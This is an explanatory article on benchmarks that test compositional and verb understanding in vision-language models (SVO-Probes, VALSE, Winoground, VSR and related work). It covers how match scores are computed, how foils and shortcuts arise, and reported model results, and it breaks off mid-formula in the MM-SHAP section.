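# Compositional and shortcut failures of vision-language models: SVO-Probes, VALSE, Winoground, VSR and their successors

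## How a model scores a picture against a sentence, and what these tests look for

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes both images and text as input. People use these models to search photo collections, caption pictures and answer questions about them. Since 2021, researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with known answers) to find out how much of a sentence these models can relate to a picture. The concern is that a model may recognise the objects in a picture but not how they relate to each other. For example, a photograph of a dog chasing a man and one of a man chasing a dog both contain a dog and a man. A model that only recognises the objects can tell either photograph from one of a harbour, but it cannot tell which of the two matches "a dog chases a man".

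That caption and its reversal, "a man chases a dog", contain the same words but mean different things. The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine as well as on which words it has, a property called compositionality. To match the two captions to the two photographs, a model must keep track of who chases whom. Keeping each role or property attached to the right object is called binding.

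A foil is a correct caption or image with one element changed to make it wrong. For the photograph of the dog chasing the man, "a man chases a dog" and "a cat chases a man" are both foils, though a model can reject the second just by detecting that there is no cat. A shortcut is a cue that lets a model get the right answer without the ability being tested. If "a dog chases a man" is more common in written English than "a man chases a dog", a model that always picks the more common sentence will be right about this photograph without using the image.

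### Three kinds of model and their match scores

Nearly all of these tests use a match score, the number a model assigns to how well a caption fits an image. Models compute this score differently depending on how they are built.

A dual encoder has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a single vector (a list of numbers), and the match score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The networks don't interact before this comparison, so any information about who chases whom in "a dog chases a man" must already be in the sentence's vector. The best-known dual encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, they trained it to pick out the N true pairings among the N × N possible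 ones. Their batch size was 32,768, so each step included about a billion wrong pairings and 32,768 right ones.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write this contrastive loss as

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

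The vectors of image i and its caption, x_i and y_i, are both scaled to length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The left-hand fraction is the share of weight that image i gives to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the share that caption i gives to its own image among all the images. The loss falls as both shares approach one. The learned number t sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the weights. At 100, the ceiling in CLIP's training, a cosine higher by 0.05 gives the right caption about 150 times the weight of a rival. SigLIP, the model Zhai and colleagues propose, replaces the shares with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image-caption pair. Both versions assume that the other captions in the batch do not fit the image, which Zhai and colleagues acknowledge is only roughly true. Because a random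 batch rarely contains both a caption and its reversal, word order rarely determines which caption is correct during training.

A cross-encoder processes image and text together. *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) builds one on the language model BERT. An object detector first picks out regions of the image. Regions and words then pass through two parallel stacks of layers, and at several points each stack takes in information from the other. The model's representation of "chases" can therefore include information about the region with the dog before the model computes a score. The model then multiplies a summary vector of the image by a summary vector of the text, element by element, and a final layer turns the product into the match score, which is the probability that the two belong together.

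A joint encoder learns to score pairs through a training task called image-text matching. The model receives an image with either its own caption or a mismatched one and learns to tell which it is. ViLBERT's mismatches are random replacements, and according to *12-in-1* (2019), its original training used the true caption half the time. *A Survey of Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models* (2022) describes the task as coarse-grained alignment. The description fits because a random caption usually differs from the right one in almost everything, so recognising one object is often enough to reject it. In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) made the task harder for their model ALBEF by drawing mismatched captions from the same batch and favouring captions that already resemble the image. ALBEF also combines the two designs. Its separate encoders, trained with a contrastive loss,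 feed a joint encoder trained with a matching loss, so it produces both kinds of score.

The dual encoder needs less computation because it computes each vector once and can then compare millions of them quickly, whereas a cross-encoder has to process every image–caption pair from scratch.

Here, a generative model is a language model that also reads images and answers in text, such as GPT-4.1. It has no built-in match score, and *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) called evaluating such models on one of the main tests "not straightforward". One way to test the match is to ask the model whether the caption fits. Another is to compute the caption's probability given the image, by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the image and the words before it. VisualGPTScore, from *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023),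 is a score of this type. The weakness of such scores is that a common sentence gets a high probability with almost any picture. A third way is to turn the generative model into a dual encoder. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), Beňová, Gregor and Šimko prompted Qwen2.5-VL to express an image or a caption "in one word", took the internal vector at that point, and trained the model briefly with a contrastive loss.

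### Why retrieval and question answering did not settle the matter

By 2020, cross-encoders had the best results on the standard tasks of visual question answering and image retrieval. Neither result shows that a model can tell which dog in a picture is chasing and which is fleeing.

In visual question answering, a model gets a photograph and a question about it, but it can often guess the answer from the question alone. Most bananas are yellow, for example, so a model can usually answer a question about a banana's colour without using the photograph. Regularities of this kind are called language priors. In 2016, Peng Zhang and colleagues found that a model given only the questions from the most popular dataset of the time could answer almost half of them correctly. Yash Goyal and colleagues then rebalanced the dataset by adding, for many questions, a similar photograph with a different answer,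 which removes much of the benefit of guessing from the text.

In image retrieval, the model gets a caption and must rank the matching image above all others in a collection. This can be too easy, because if only one image shows a dog and a man, the model can find it just by recognising a dog and a man. Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding*, followed models through training and found that retrieval improved steadily while scores on many finer-grained tasks fluctuated, and some skills, such as counting, got worse.

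Beňová and colleagues measured how the choice of wrong answers affects a model's accuracy. For 100 captions from SVO-Probes, one of the four main tests, CLIP scored the right image above a random one 96% of the time. The figure was 87% against the benchmark's own foils and 77% against wrong images that other models had ranked in their top ten. On this benchmark, then, hand-built foils are harder than random images but easier than the near misses that a search returns. On SugarCrepe, a later benchmark of fluent wrong captions, the foils were harder than the near misses. Retrieval scores can also be too low, because a benchmark counts an image as correct only if it carries the right label. Human judges accepted the top result for 54–90% of the queries, depending on the model, but only 6–21% were correct according to the labels. Beňová and colleagues also tested whether passing the foil test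 on a query was linked to retrieving a correct item first for the same query, and detected no link. With 100 queries in each direction, they could have missed a weak one, but for now neither measure can be used as a substitute for the other.

### FOIL it! and the caption that gives itself away

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) introduced the direct ancestor of the present tests in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. They took photographs and captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and replaced one noun in each caption with another from the same category, such as "dog" with "cat" or "bicycle" with "motorcycle". They replaced a noun only if it was mentioned in more than one of the image's captions, and only with an object that was not among the image's labels. From the candidates, they kept the altered caption, or foil, that an automatic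 captioning system rated most probable. This produced 297,268 pairs of original and foil captions for 97,847 images.

The best model of the time, after training on the task, labelled only 64% of captions correctly, where chance is 50%. It accepted 92% of the true captions but rejected only 36% of the foils. A captioning model, scored by the probability it gave each caption, got 42%, which is below chance. The majority verdict of three human judges was right 93% of the time. A model given only the captions reached 56%, and Shekhar and colleagues concluded that language bias in the dataset was minimal.

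Foiled captions could usually be detected from their words alone. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, trained a small classifier on the words in each caption, without their order or the image, and it reached 89%. In 97% of cases, the word that weighed most in its decision was the foil word. A text-only model of the type Shekhar and colleagues had used scored 85%, so the earlier 56% apparently reflected a poorly trained baseline. When Madhyastha and colleagues added a count of the objects in the picture, accuracy rose to 96%, above the human figure. Word lists and object counts contain no information about who does what to whom, so FOIL it! cannot measure binding. The researchers detected this bias in the noun swaps but not in companion sets with foiled verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions.

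A model can use two shortcuts to pick out the true caption without using the image. One is frequency. Some nouns appear more often in foils than in true captions, and a classifier trained on the dataset can learn which. The other is plausibility, which requires no training on the dataset. In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2022) gave the captions to GPT-2, a text-only language model, and picked the likelier sentence of each pair, which was right 81% of the time. On the same material, ViLBERT, which had access to the images, ranked the true caption higher in 87% of pairs, well above the 50% expected by chance but only six points above the text-only baseline.

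### From a score to a mark, and the four main tests

ViLBERT's 87% also depends on the task. Its accuracy on FOIL it! dropped to 56% when Parcalabescu and colleagues had it label each caption separately as right or wrong. *Probing Image–Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) reports the same pattern in a close copy of ViLBERT, which accepted 99% of true captions but rejected only 12% of foils. Training on COCO captions instead of noisier web captions raised the share of foils rejected to 49%, so part of the failure came from unfamiliar material. The model gives any roughly correct caption a high score, and the true caption's score is often only slightly higher.

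Researchers disagree about which way of marking is fairer. Hendricks and Nematzadeh prefer a fixed threshold of 0.5, because a ranking marks a model correct when it gives 0.91 to the right picture and 0.90 to the wrong one, even though it has misjudged the wrong one. But a ranking works for dual encoders such as CLIP, whose cosines have no natural cut-off between true and false. For that reason, *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) leaves CLIP out of a true-or-false test. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022), Liu, Emerson and Collier include CLIP by comparing the image's score for a statement with its score for the opposite, such as "facing" against "facing away from", and taking the higher as CLIP's answer. Accuracies on the same benchmark are comparable only when the marking rule is the same. Bugliarello and colleagues,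 for instance, marked SVO-Probes by ranking, not by its original threshold.

The four main tests differ in what they change. SVO-Probes keeps the caption and changes the picture. For example, "a dog chases a man" might come with a photograph of a dog licking a man. VALSE changes the caption instead, and one part of it swaps the roles as in the running example. Winoground (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) supplies two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, so a list of the words can't show which caption belongs to which picture. VSR (Liu and colleagues) pairs one picture with one statement about where things are, such as "the dog is behind the man".

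Winoground tests whether a model picks the right caption for each image (text score), the right image for each caption (image score), and both (group score). To earn the group score, a model must score both true pairings higher than both false ones. If the four scores are random, this happens in 4 of their 24 possible orders, so the chance level is 16.67%, as Thrush and colleagues state. The 12.5% in Bugliarello and colleagues' comparison does not fit this rule.

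| Test | Date | What changes | Size | Main measure | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | 2021 | Picture | Over 48,000 image–sentence pairs | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs | 50% |
| VALSE | 2022 | Caption | About 6,800 caption–foil pairs | Share of pairs in which the true caption scores higher | 50% |
| Winoground | 2022 | Both | 400 items, each with two images and two captions | Text, image and group score | 25%, 25% and 16.67% |
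| VSR | 2022 | True or false statement about one picture | 10,972 statements | Accuracy | 50% |

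## SVO-Probes: testing verbs by changing the picture

SVO-Probes gives a model one sentence and two photographs, only one of which fits the sentence. The wrong photograph shows a scene with a different subject, verb or object (hence "SVO"). This prevents the shortcut that spoiled FOIL it!, because a model that uses only the words gives both photographs the same score and cannot do better than chance. Hendricks and Nematzadeh built the test at DeepMind to find out whether cross-encoders recognise verbs or rely on the nouns.

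### Building the test

Hendricks and Nematzadeh started from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web images, because most cross-encoders of the time had been trained on it. From the captions they took verbs that occur at least 50 times or that annotators of an older dataset, imSitu, had marked as recognisable in pictures. They then used a parser to extract subject–verb–object triplets. They discarded triplets that occurred fewer than five times and kept a triplet only if another differed from it in the verb alone. This left 11,230 triplets with 421 verbs.

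One subject-verb-object triplet in SVO-Probes is ⟨girl, lie, grass⟩. Its subject negative is ⟨puppy, lie, grass⟩, its verb negative is ⟨girl, sit, grass⟩, and its object negative is ⟨girl, lie, beach⟩.

Five pictures for each subject–verb–object triplet came from Google's image search, excluding any already in Conceptual Captions. Crowd workers then worked in three rounds. In the first, three people checked whether each picture showed the subject, the verb and the object, and 58% of the pictures got at least two votes. In the second, workers wrote a short sentence for each picture using all three words, or declined if the words would not combine, and 86% of the pictures passed. In the third, three people saw the sentence with the right and the wrong picture and chose which one it described, with "both" and "neither" as options. At least two had to agree, and 68% of the pairs passed. The finished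 test has about 14,000 pictures and over 48,000 image–sentence pairs, roughly 12,000 matching and 36,000 not.

### What the first models scored

The base model was the close copy of ViLBERT described above, scored using the 0.5 threshold. Hendricks and Nematzadeh gave matching and non-matching pairs equal weight in the average, so a model that always answers "match" gets 50%.

| What differs in the wrong picture | Matching pairs accepted | Non-matching pairs rejected | Average |
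|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4% | 39.5% | 67.0% |
| Verb | 93.8% | 27.8% | 60.8% |
| Object | 94.4% | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| All pairs | 93.8% | 34.8% | 64.3% |

They also tested six variants of the model, and all of them did worst on verbs. The best, at 69.5% overall, was trained without the task of reconstructing hidden image regions. Its image retrieval accuracy was almost the same as the base model's, so retrieval did not reveal the difference. A variant in which information passes from the image to the text, but not back, scored 68.1% even though it was clearly worse at retrieval. A simple baseline that multiplies pooled image features by pooled text features reached 66.3%, so the base model's extra components for relating words to image regions brought no gain on this measure.

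### Word frequency, word similarity and cleaner captions

Verbs don't seem to be harder only because the test uses rarer ones. Hendricks and Nematzadeh grouped the triplets by how often they occur in Conceptual Captions (fewer than 10 times, 10 to 200, over 200). In every group, the model rejected verb negatives least often and object negatives most often, with subject negatives in between.

Similarity in meaning between the swapped words does not explain why verbs are hard for the model. In word2vec, which places words used in similar contexts close together, the average cosine between the two words' vectors was 0.49 for subjects, 0.29 for verbs and 0.27 for objects, so the swapped verbs are hardly more alike than the swapped objects. Similarity can help explain why subjects are harder than objects, since "child" and "adult" are easy to confuse, but part of that gap remains even for identical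 nouns. On 21 nouns that appear in both positions, the model rejected 42.9% of the subject negatives and 56.4% of the object negatives.

Training on COCO instead of Conceptual Captions raised the overall average from 64.3% to 68.0%. COCO is smaller, but its captions were written by people specifically to describe the images. Hendricks and Nematzadeh suggest that training on noisy web captions leads a model to accept any loosely related sentence. The COCO-trained model did reject twice as many verb negatives, 55.5% against 27.8%, but it also accepted only 75.2% of matching pairs, down from 93.8%. Most of the change came from answering "no match" more often, and only the 3.7-point rise in the average reflects better discrimination.

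### A bias towards "match"

A model can fail on a verb negative in two ways. It may ignore the verb, or it may score the wrong picture lower than the right one but still score both above 0.5. The second is likely because these models were trained mostly on random mismatches, where a caption with the right subject and object was nearly always the true one. After such training, a high score for "a girl lies on the grass" is a reasonable estimate even when the picture shows a girl sitting on the grass.

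The published rates allow a rough check. The base model accepted 93.8% of matching pairs and 72.2% of verb negatives, so its scores for the two groups do differ. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a standard formula from signal detection theory gives the chance that a random matching pair outscores a random verb negative:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.938)-\Phi^{-1}(0.722)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.75$$

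Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. The same calculation gives about 0.83 for subjects and 0.88 for objects. These estimates depend on the assumed curves, but they suggest that the 60.8% for verbs understates how well the model can tell them apart. Verbs still score lower than subjects and objects.

Hendricks and Nematzadeh object that ranking rewards even a tiny lead. This is a good objection when a system has to judge a single picture, for example to check a caption before publication, but a weaker one when testing whether a model uses the verb. If nothing in the two photographs gave the answer away, a model that ignored the verb would rank the right one first only half the time, however small the gaps between its scores. Consistently scoring the right photograph higher across thousands of such pairs would therefore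 be evidence that the model uses the verb, even if each lead is tiny.

Both of them later worked with Bugliarello and colleagues, who scored SVO-Probes by ranking so that they could include models without a yes-or-no output. With this method, CLIP scored 79.0% on verbs. Flamingo, a large generative model from DeepMind, scored 86.7%, and X-VLM, which also learns to match phrases to regions of the image, scored 88.4%. These models are newer than those tested in 2021, so the change in scoring accounts for only part of the improvement.

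Two papers from 2025 report similar figures. In *DisCoCLIP*, Lo, Hawashin and colleagues (2025) retested CLIP and BLIP, which combines separate and joint encoders. *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) includes results for GroupViT, a dual encoder that gathers image patches into object-like groups.

| Model, marked by ranking | Subject | Verb | Object | Source |
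|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.6% | 79.0% | 88.1% | Bugliarello and colleagues |
| BLIP-2 | 87.6% | 84.6% | 91.7% | Bugliarello and colleagues |
| Flamingo | 90.1% | 86.7% | 92.3% | Bugliarello and colleagues |
| X-VLM | 90.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% | Bugliarello and colleagues |
| CLIP | 82.8% | 77.6% | 90.1% | Lo and colleagues |
| BLIP | 91.9% | 88.6% | 96.4% | Lo and colleagues |
| GroupViT | 81.6% | 77.3% | 91.7% | *Discovering Meaningful Units* |

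Every model here still does worst on verbs, scoring 2 to 5 points lower than on subjects and 6 to 14 points lower than on objects. More training data seems to help with verbs in particular. A text encoder trained on three million captions to work with GroupViT's image encoder scored 69.5% on verbs and 89.0% on objects. GroupViT's own text encoder, which is larger and was trained on about ten times as much data, scored nearly eight points higher on verbs but less than three points higher on objects.

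Reported scores for BLIP conflict. Bugliarello and colleagues report 49–51% overall for four versions of the model, which is chance, while Lo and colleagues report 91.6%. The four versions at chance could not tell apart pictures with different objects, yet they found a correct caption for over 70% of COCO images. Their low scores are therefore more likely to come from a fault in the scoring than from a failure to understand the sentences.

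Chung, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *MASS*, made the test stricter by scoring it as Winoground does, with two captions and two pictures per item. CLIP chose the right picture for both captions in 38.3% of items, and in 31.8% it also chose the right caption for both pictures. Chance is 25% and 16.7%. Even if CLIP had chosen the right picture for one caption in every remaining item, its ordinary ranking accuracy would be 69%, far below the 82% that Bugliarello and colleagues measured, so the two sets of items cannot be equivalent.

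The test is also shrinking, because it consists of links to pictures on the web. Bugliarello and colleagues could get 30,578 pairs in November 2022. In May 2025, Lo and colleagues could download only 8,984 of the 14,097 pictures. The three 2025 papers ran SVO-Probes on models first released in 2021 or 2022, or on their own text encoders, so they do not show how current generative models would perform.

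### Photographs that differ in more than the verb

In a blog post about the test, Hendricks and Nematzadeh wrote that the negative examples "differ in only one way". This is true of the triplets, but the photographs come from separate searches and can differ in other ways. In their illustration for the sentence "A player tries to catch the ball", the right picture shows a player catching a football and the wrong one shows a player kicking a soccer ball. A model can choose between them by the type of ball, without recognising either action.

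Such differences can also lower a model's score. If the girl lying on the grass is small and half hidden while the girl sitting on it fills the frame, a model may score the wrong picture higher for reasons unrelated to the verb. Pictures that show the same scene with one detail changed avoid both problems, but they came later.

SVO-Probes also does not test binding, since recognising all three words is enough to pick the right picture. Lo and colleagues showed this with a text encoder that multiplies word vectors and so ignores their order. After training on part of the SVO-Probes data, it scored 81.0% overall, against 82.4% for CLIP, which had no such training. They then swapped subject and object in 95 captions, turning "A woman holds a puppy" into "A puppy holds a woman", and tested whether models could pick the true caption. CLIP got 57.9% and BLIP only 36.8%, although BLIP was the best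 model on the original test. Lo and colleagues caution that 95 pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but the contrast shows that a high score on SVO-Probes does not indicate whether a model can distinguish subject from object.

### Filling in the missing verb

Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, argued that the match score is the wrong measure because it reduces the picture and sentence to one number and comes from a training task with easy mismatches. They proposed guided masking, which uses another task from the models' training. The model receives the correct picture and its sentence with the verb blanked out, as in "A person ___ on a trail", and must predict the missing verb. An answer counts as correct if the verb, in any grammatical form, is among the model's five most likely words.

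They tried this on ViLBERT and three other cross-encoders from 2019. They write that the verb was correct in more than 75% of captions, but their figures for SVO-Probes range from 73.9% to 74.6%. They conclude that such models understand verbs better than the matching test suggests.

Much of this success comes from the text. With the whole picture hidden, the same models still found the verb in 60–63% of captions, so the picture adds only 11 to 15 points. BERT, the text-only model they were built from, found it in 36.1%. Most of the difference between 36% and 60% probably comes from training on captions, which teaches a model what people in photographs usually do on trails and beaches. Allowing five guesses also makes the measure lenient on the distinction SVO-Probes was designed to test, because a model that lists both "sit" and "lie" for the girl on the grass gets full credit without choosing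 between them.

Beňová and colleagues also repeated the matching test. The four models averaged 45–47% on verb pairs, below chance, and ViLBERT improved from 46.3% to 65.2% when the picture was hidden. Both results come from the way they averaged. They counted every pair equally, and two-thirds of the pairs are non-matching, so a model scores higher by rejecting more pairs. If matching and non-matching pairs get equal weight as groups, as in Hendricks and Nematzadeh, the same data give 57–59% with the picture and 51–54% without it, so the picture does affect scores on the matching test, though weakly.

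### Verbs that depend on context

Some verbs describe a posture or movement visible in the picture, while others require a guess about the situation. *CV-Probes* (Beňová, Gregor and Gatt, 2024) uses 27 of these context-dependent verbs, such as "beg", "baptize" and "interview". It pairs pictures of these actions with similar ones to which the verb does not apply. For example, a caption about sitting fits both a woman begging in the street and a woman merely sitting there with a cup, but a caption about begging fits only the first. The dataset is small, with 117 image–caption pairs for the context-dependent verbs and 172 for plain descriptions.

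Five models classified each caption as matching the picture or not. The table gives their accuracy on the captions with context-dependent verbs, and the last column averages the two conditions.

| Model | Accepts "begs" for the begging picture | Rejects "begs" for the sitting picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 38.5% | 75.6% | 57.0% |
| ALBEF | 63.3% | 75.0% | 69.1% |
| BLIP | 77.8% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
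| BLIP-2 | 62.4% | 89.5% | 76.0% |
| FLAVA | 98.3% | 20.4% | 59.3% |

The threshold problem affects these results too. FLAVA, whose training included no mismatches chosen to be difficult, accepts almost every caption. BLIP-2 appears best at rejecting the wrong verb, but it also rejects more than a third of the correct captions. BLIP has a slight lead when accepting correct captions and rejecting wrong ones both count.

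To test whether the verb drives these answers, Beňová and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each word pushes a model towards "match". These values average the change in the model's output when a word is added to different combinations of the other words and image parts. In 50 samples with shortened captions, the verb's average push in BLIP was 0.23 when the model wrongly accepted a caption such as "begs" for the sitting picture, and 0.02 when it correctly rejected one. If BLIP had detected the mismatch, the value for correct rejections should have been clearly negative. The difference between 0.23 and 0.02 is less informative, because words will tend to push towards "match" when the model answers "match". Beňová and colleagues also had no human scores for comparison, so some of the errors may come from pictures in which people would also disagree about who is begging.

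## VALSE: testing six linguistic phenomena by changing the caption

VALSE, short for Vision And Language Structured Evaluation, reverses the design of SVO-Probes by pairing a single photograph with a true caption and a foil that differs in a word or phrase. Differences between photographs therefore cannot affect the score, but the wording of the sentences can, as it did in FOIL it!. Parcalabescu and colleagues built in several safeguards against this, then checked how well they worked by giving the sentences to language models without the pictures.

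### The six parts

| Part | Caption | Foil | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There are no animals shown. | There are animals shown. | 505 |
| Plurality | A small copper vase with some flowers in it. | A small copper vase with exactly one flower in it. | 851 |
| Counting | There are four zebras. | There are six zebras. | 2,459 |
| Spatial relations | A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table. | A cat plays with a pocket knife underneath a table. | 535 |
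| Actions | A man shouts at a woman. | A woman shouts at a man. | 1,597 |
| Coreference | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No. | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? Yes. | 812 |

VALSE tests counting with three sets. In the balanced set (868 items), each number appears about as often in captions as in foils. The small-number set (900 items) uses only the numbers zero to three. In the adversarial set (691 items), the true number is always four or more and the foil's number is three or less. A model that favours small numbers because they are common in its training data should score below chance on the adversarial set.

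One set in the actions part replaces the verb, for example "shouts" with "smiles" (648 items), and the other swaps the participants, as in the table (949 items). The swapped captions contain the same words as the originals, so the second set is VALSE's most direct test of binding.

Coreference is the link between a pronoun and what it refers to. In VALSE's coreference test, each caption comes with a question and its answer. The foils change only the answer, from "yes" to "no" or the reverse, because replacing the pronoun would often make the text incoherent. This makes the test closer to question answering than its name suggests. For example, when a caption about a man on a bench comes with the question "Is this outside?", a model can answer from the picture without linking "this" to anything in the caption.

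### Making and checking the foils

The safeguards address three problems: words that are more common in foils than in captions, foils that sound odd, and foils that happen to be true.

1. **Balanced word frequencies.** Parcalabescu and colleagues tried to make each changed word about as common in captions as in foils. If one spatial foil replaced "on" with "underneath", for instance, they looked for another that did the opposite. In the plurality part, they put a phrase such as "some" or "exactly one" in both sentences, so that its presence would not give away the foil.
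2. **Foils proposed by a language model.** For spatial relations, they blanked out the preposition and had the language model SpanBERT fill the gap. They kept its best suggestion that differed from the original and occurred in real captions. BERT proposed the replacement verbs, and a dictionary check removed near-synonyms. The other foils came from fixed rules.
3. **A grammar filter.** For plurality and spatial relations, they discarded foils that scored below 0.8 on an automatic measure of grammaticality called GRUEN.
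4. **An entailment filter.** A foil is useless if it follows from the caption. If a mother scolds her son, for example, then she also talks to him. A language model trained to detect such relations compared each pair, and for plurality and spatial relations only foils that it labelled as contradicting the caption survived. It made too many errors on actions, where it would have removed many good foils.
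5. **Human validation.** Three crowd workers saw each picture with both sentences and chose which one described it, with "both", "neither" and "cannot tell" as options. An item passed if at least two chose the caption alone.

In the last step, 87.7% of 8,782 items passed. Without the 1,000 items from FOIL it!, the rate for the six parts was 86.9%. Workers qualified by preferring the true caption at least 70% of the time in a trial, which may have raised the rate a little. Agreement was weakest on spatial relations, where all three workers chose only the caption for just 52% of the candidates. VALSE has no human accuracy score, so it is unclear how close to 100% a model could get on spatial relations.

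The balancing worked better for some phenomena than for others. Parcalabescu and colleagues report a divergence that is 0 when the changed phrases are equally common in captions and foils, and 1 when the two sets have no phrases in common. The divergence is 0 for swapped roles and 0.11 for spatial relations, but 0.47 for replaced verbs and 0.77 for plurality. For FOIL it! it is 0.43. The plurality figure is high partly because the phrases vary so much: 1,000 candidates contained 704 different phrases, many of which can have occurred only once. The imbalance also matters less in VALSE than in FOIL it!, because VALSE has no training set that could teach a model which words mark a foil.

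### Ranking accuracy and plain accuracy

VALSE's most widely reported measure is pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of items in which the true caption gets a higher match score than the foil:

$$\text{acc}_r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[s(I_k,C_k)>s(I_k,F_k)\right]$$

Here s is the match score, I_k, C_k and F_k are the picture, caption and foil of item k, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Plain accuracy instead requires the model to classify each sentence separately, as in the original scoring of SVO-Probes.

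Ranking is more lenient than accuracy because a model can rank a pair correctly and still label both sentences as matching the image. ViLBERT 12-in-1, a version of ViLBERT trained further on twelve tasks, ranked 67.7% of the spatial pairs correctly, but its accuracy when labeling each sentence separately was 53.4%. It labeled 93.5% of the true captions as matching, but also 86.7% of the foils.

### Results in 2022

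Parcalabescu and colleagues tested five vision-language models and two text-only language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. The table gives ranking accuracy (chance is 50%) and omits VisualBERT, a cross-encoder that averaged 46.4%.

| Part | ViLBERT 12-in-1 | CLIP | ViLBERT | LXMERT | GPT-1 (text only) | GPT-2 (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 95.6% | 66.9% | 65.5% | 78.6% | 61.8% | 58.0% |
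| Plurality | 72.4% | 56.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 53.1% | 51.9% |
| Counting, balanced | 76.7% | 62.1% | 58.6% | 62.2% | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| Counting, small numbers | 80.2% | 62.5% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| Counting, adversarial | 77.3% | 57.5% | 73.7% | 42.6% | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| Spatial relations | 67.7% | 64.3% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Actions, verb replaced | 65.9% | 75.6% | 70.7% | 54.8% | 65.4% | 66.8% |
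| Actions, roles swapped | 58.9% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 45.8% | 72.2% | 76.9% |
| Coreference, larger set | 75.7% | 52.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 54.5% |
| Average | 75.1% | 64.0% | 63.7% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 60.1% |

The averages also include a smaller coreference set and the FOIL it! items. Each set has equal weight, so counting, which has three sets, gets three times the weight of spatial relations, which has one.

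ViLBERT 12-in-1 had the highest average score and almost solved the existence test. Its extra training probably helped, because it included visual question answering, and the existence, counting and coreference items all come from questions and answers about pictures. On actions, it scored lower than the original ViLBERT, which lacked that training, including 58.9% against 68.3% on swapped roles.

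### Captions that can be guessed without the picture

As on FOIL it!, the text-only models picked the more likely sentence of each pair. GPT-1 still picked the true caption in 77.2% of the spatial pairs, compared with 67.7% for the best vision-language model. On swapped roles, GPT-2 reached 76.9% and the best vision-language model 68.6%.

Many of these foils are therefore less plausible than the captions they came from. Parcalabescu and colleagues give the example "A ball throws a tennis player", where the participants are swapped. A language model cannot make such a foil more plausible, because the swap leaves no choice of words. SpanBERT did propose the replacements for spatial relations, but a fluent replacement can still be less likely than the original. For example, people photograph cats on tables more often than under them. The human check did not address this either, since annotators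 only judged which sentence was true.

Because of this bias, a model can score up to about 77% on these two parts without the picture, so a high score is weak evidence that it relates the sentence to the picture. A low score is stronger evidence of a weakness. ViLBERT 12-in-1 ranked about a third of the spatial pairs wrongly, even though it had the picture and the wording alone was often enough to pick the right sentence.

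The low scores also suggest that the vision-language models of 2022 made little use of how plausible a caption was. A likely reason is that the mismatched captions in their training were usually real captions of other pictures, so a model gained nothing by rejecting odd sentences. A better test of binding would use only the pairs in which the text-only model prefers the foil. With GPT-2 as the text-only model, that would leave about 220 of the 949 role-swap pairs.

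The adversarial counting set may have a similar problem. It was meant to penalise a preference for small numbers, but GPT-1 picked the larger, correct number in 69.5% of pairs. GPT-2 did so in only 45.3%, so the bias depends on the language model. ViLBERT scored higher on this set (73.7%) than on small numbers (62.9%), and a preference for larger numbers could explain part of the difference.

### MM-SHAP: how much of a prediction comes from the text

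The text-only baseline shows what a model could do without the image, but not whether a given model uses the image. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) proposed a direct measure of how much the image and the text each contribute to a prediction.

Deleting the picture and measuring the drop in accuracy does not reliably show whether a model used the picture to judge a foil. Suppose a model correctly rejects "a cat chases a man" because the picture shows a dog. With the picture deleted, the model will probably still answer "no match", so its accuracy does not change and the picture appears to have played no part.

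MM-SHAP uses the model's output instead of its accuracy. It divides the input into n parts, which are the pieces of text and patches of the picture, and computes a Shapley value for each, as Beňová and colleagues did for the verbs in CV-Probes. If v(S) is the match score when the model receives only the parts in the set S, the value of part j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right]$$

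The bracket is the change in the score when part j joins the set S, and the fraction is the weight of that change in the average. The number of sets doubles with every extra part, so Parcalabescu and Frank used a small random sample of them. They then added up the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs, to get the text's share of the total:

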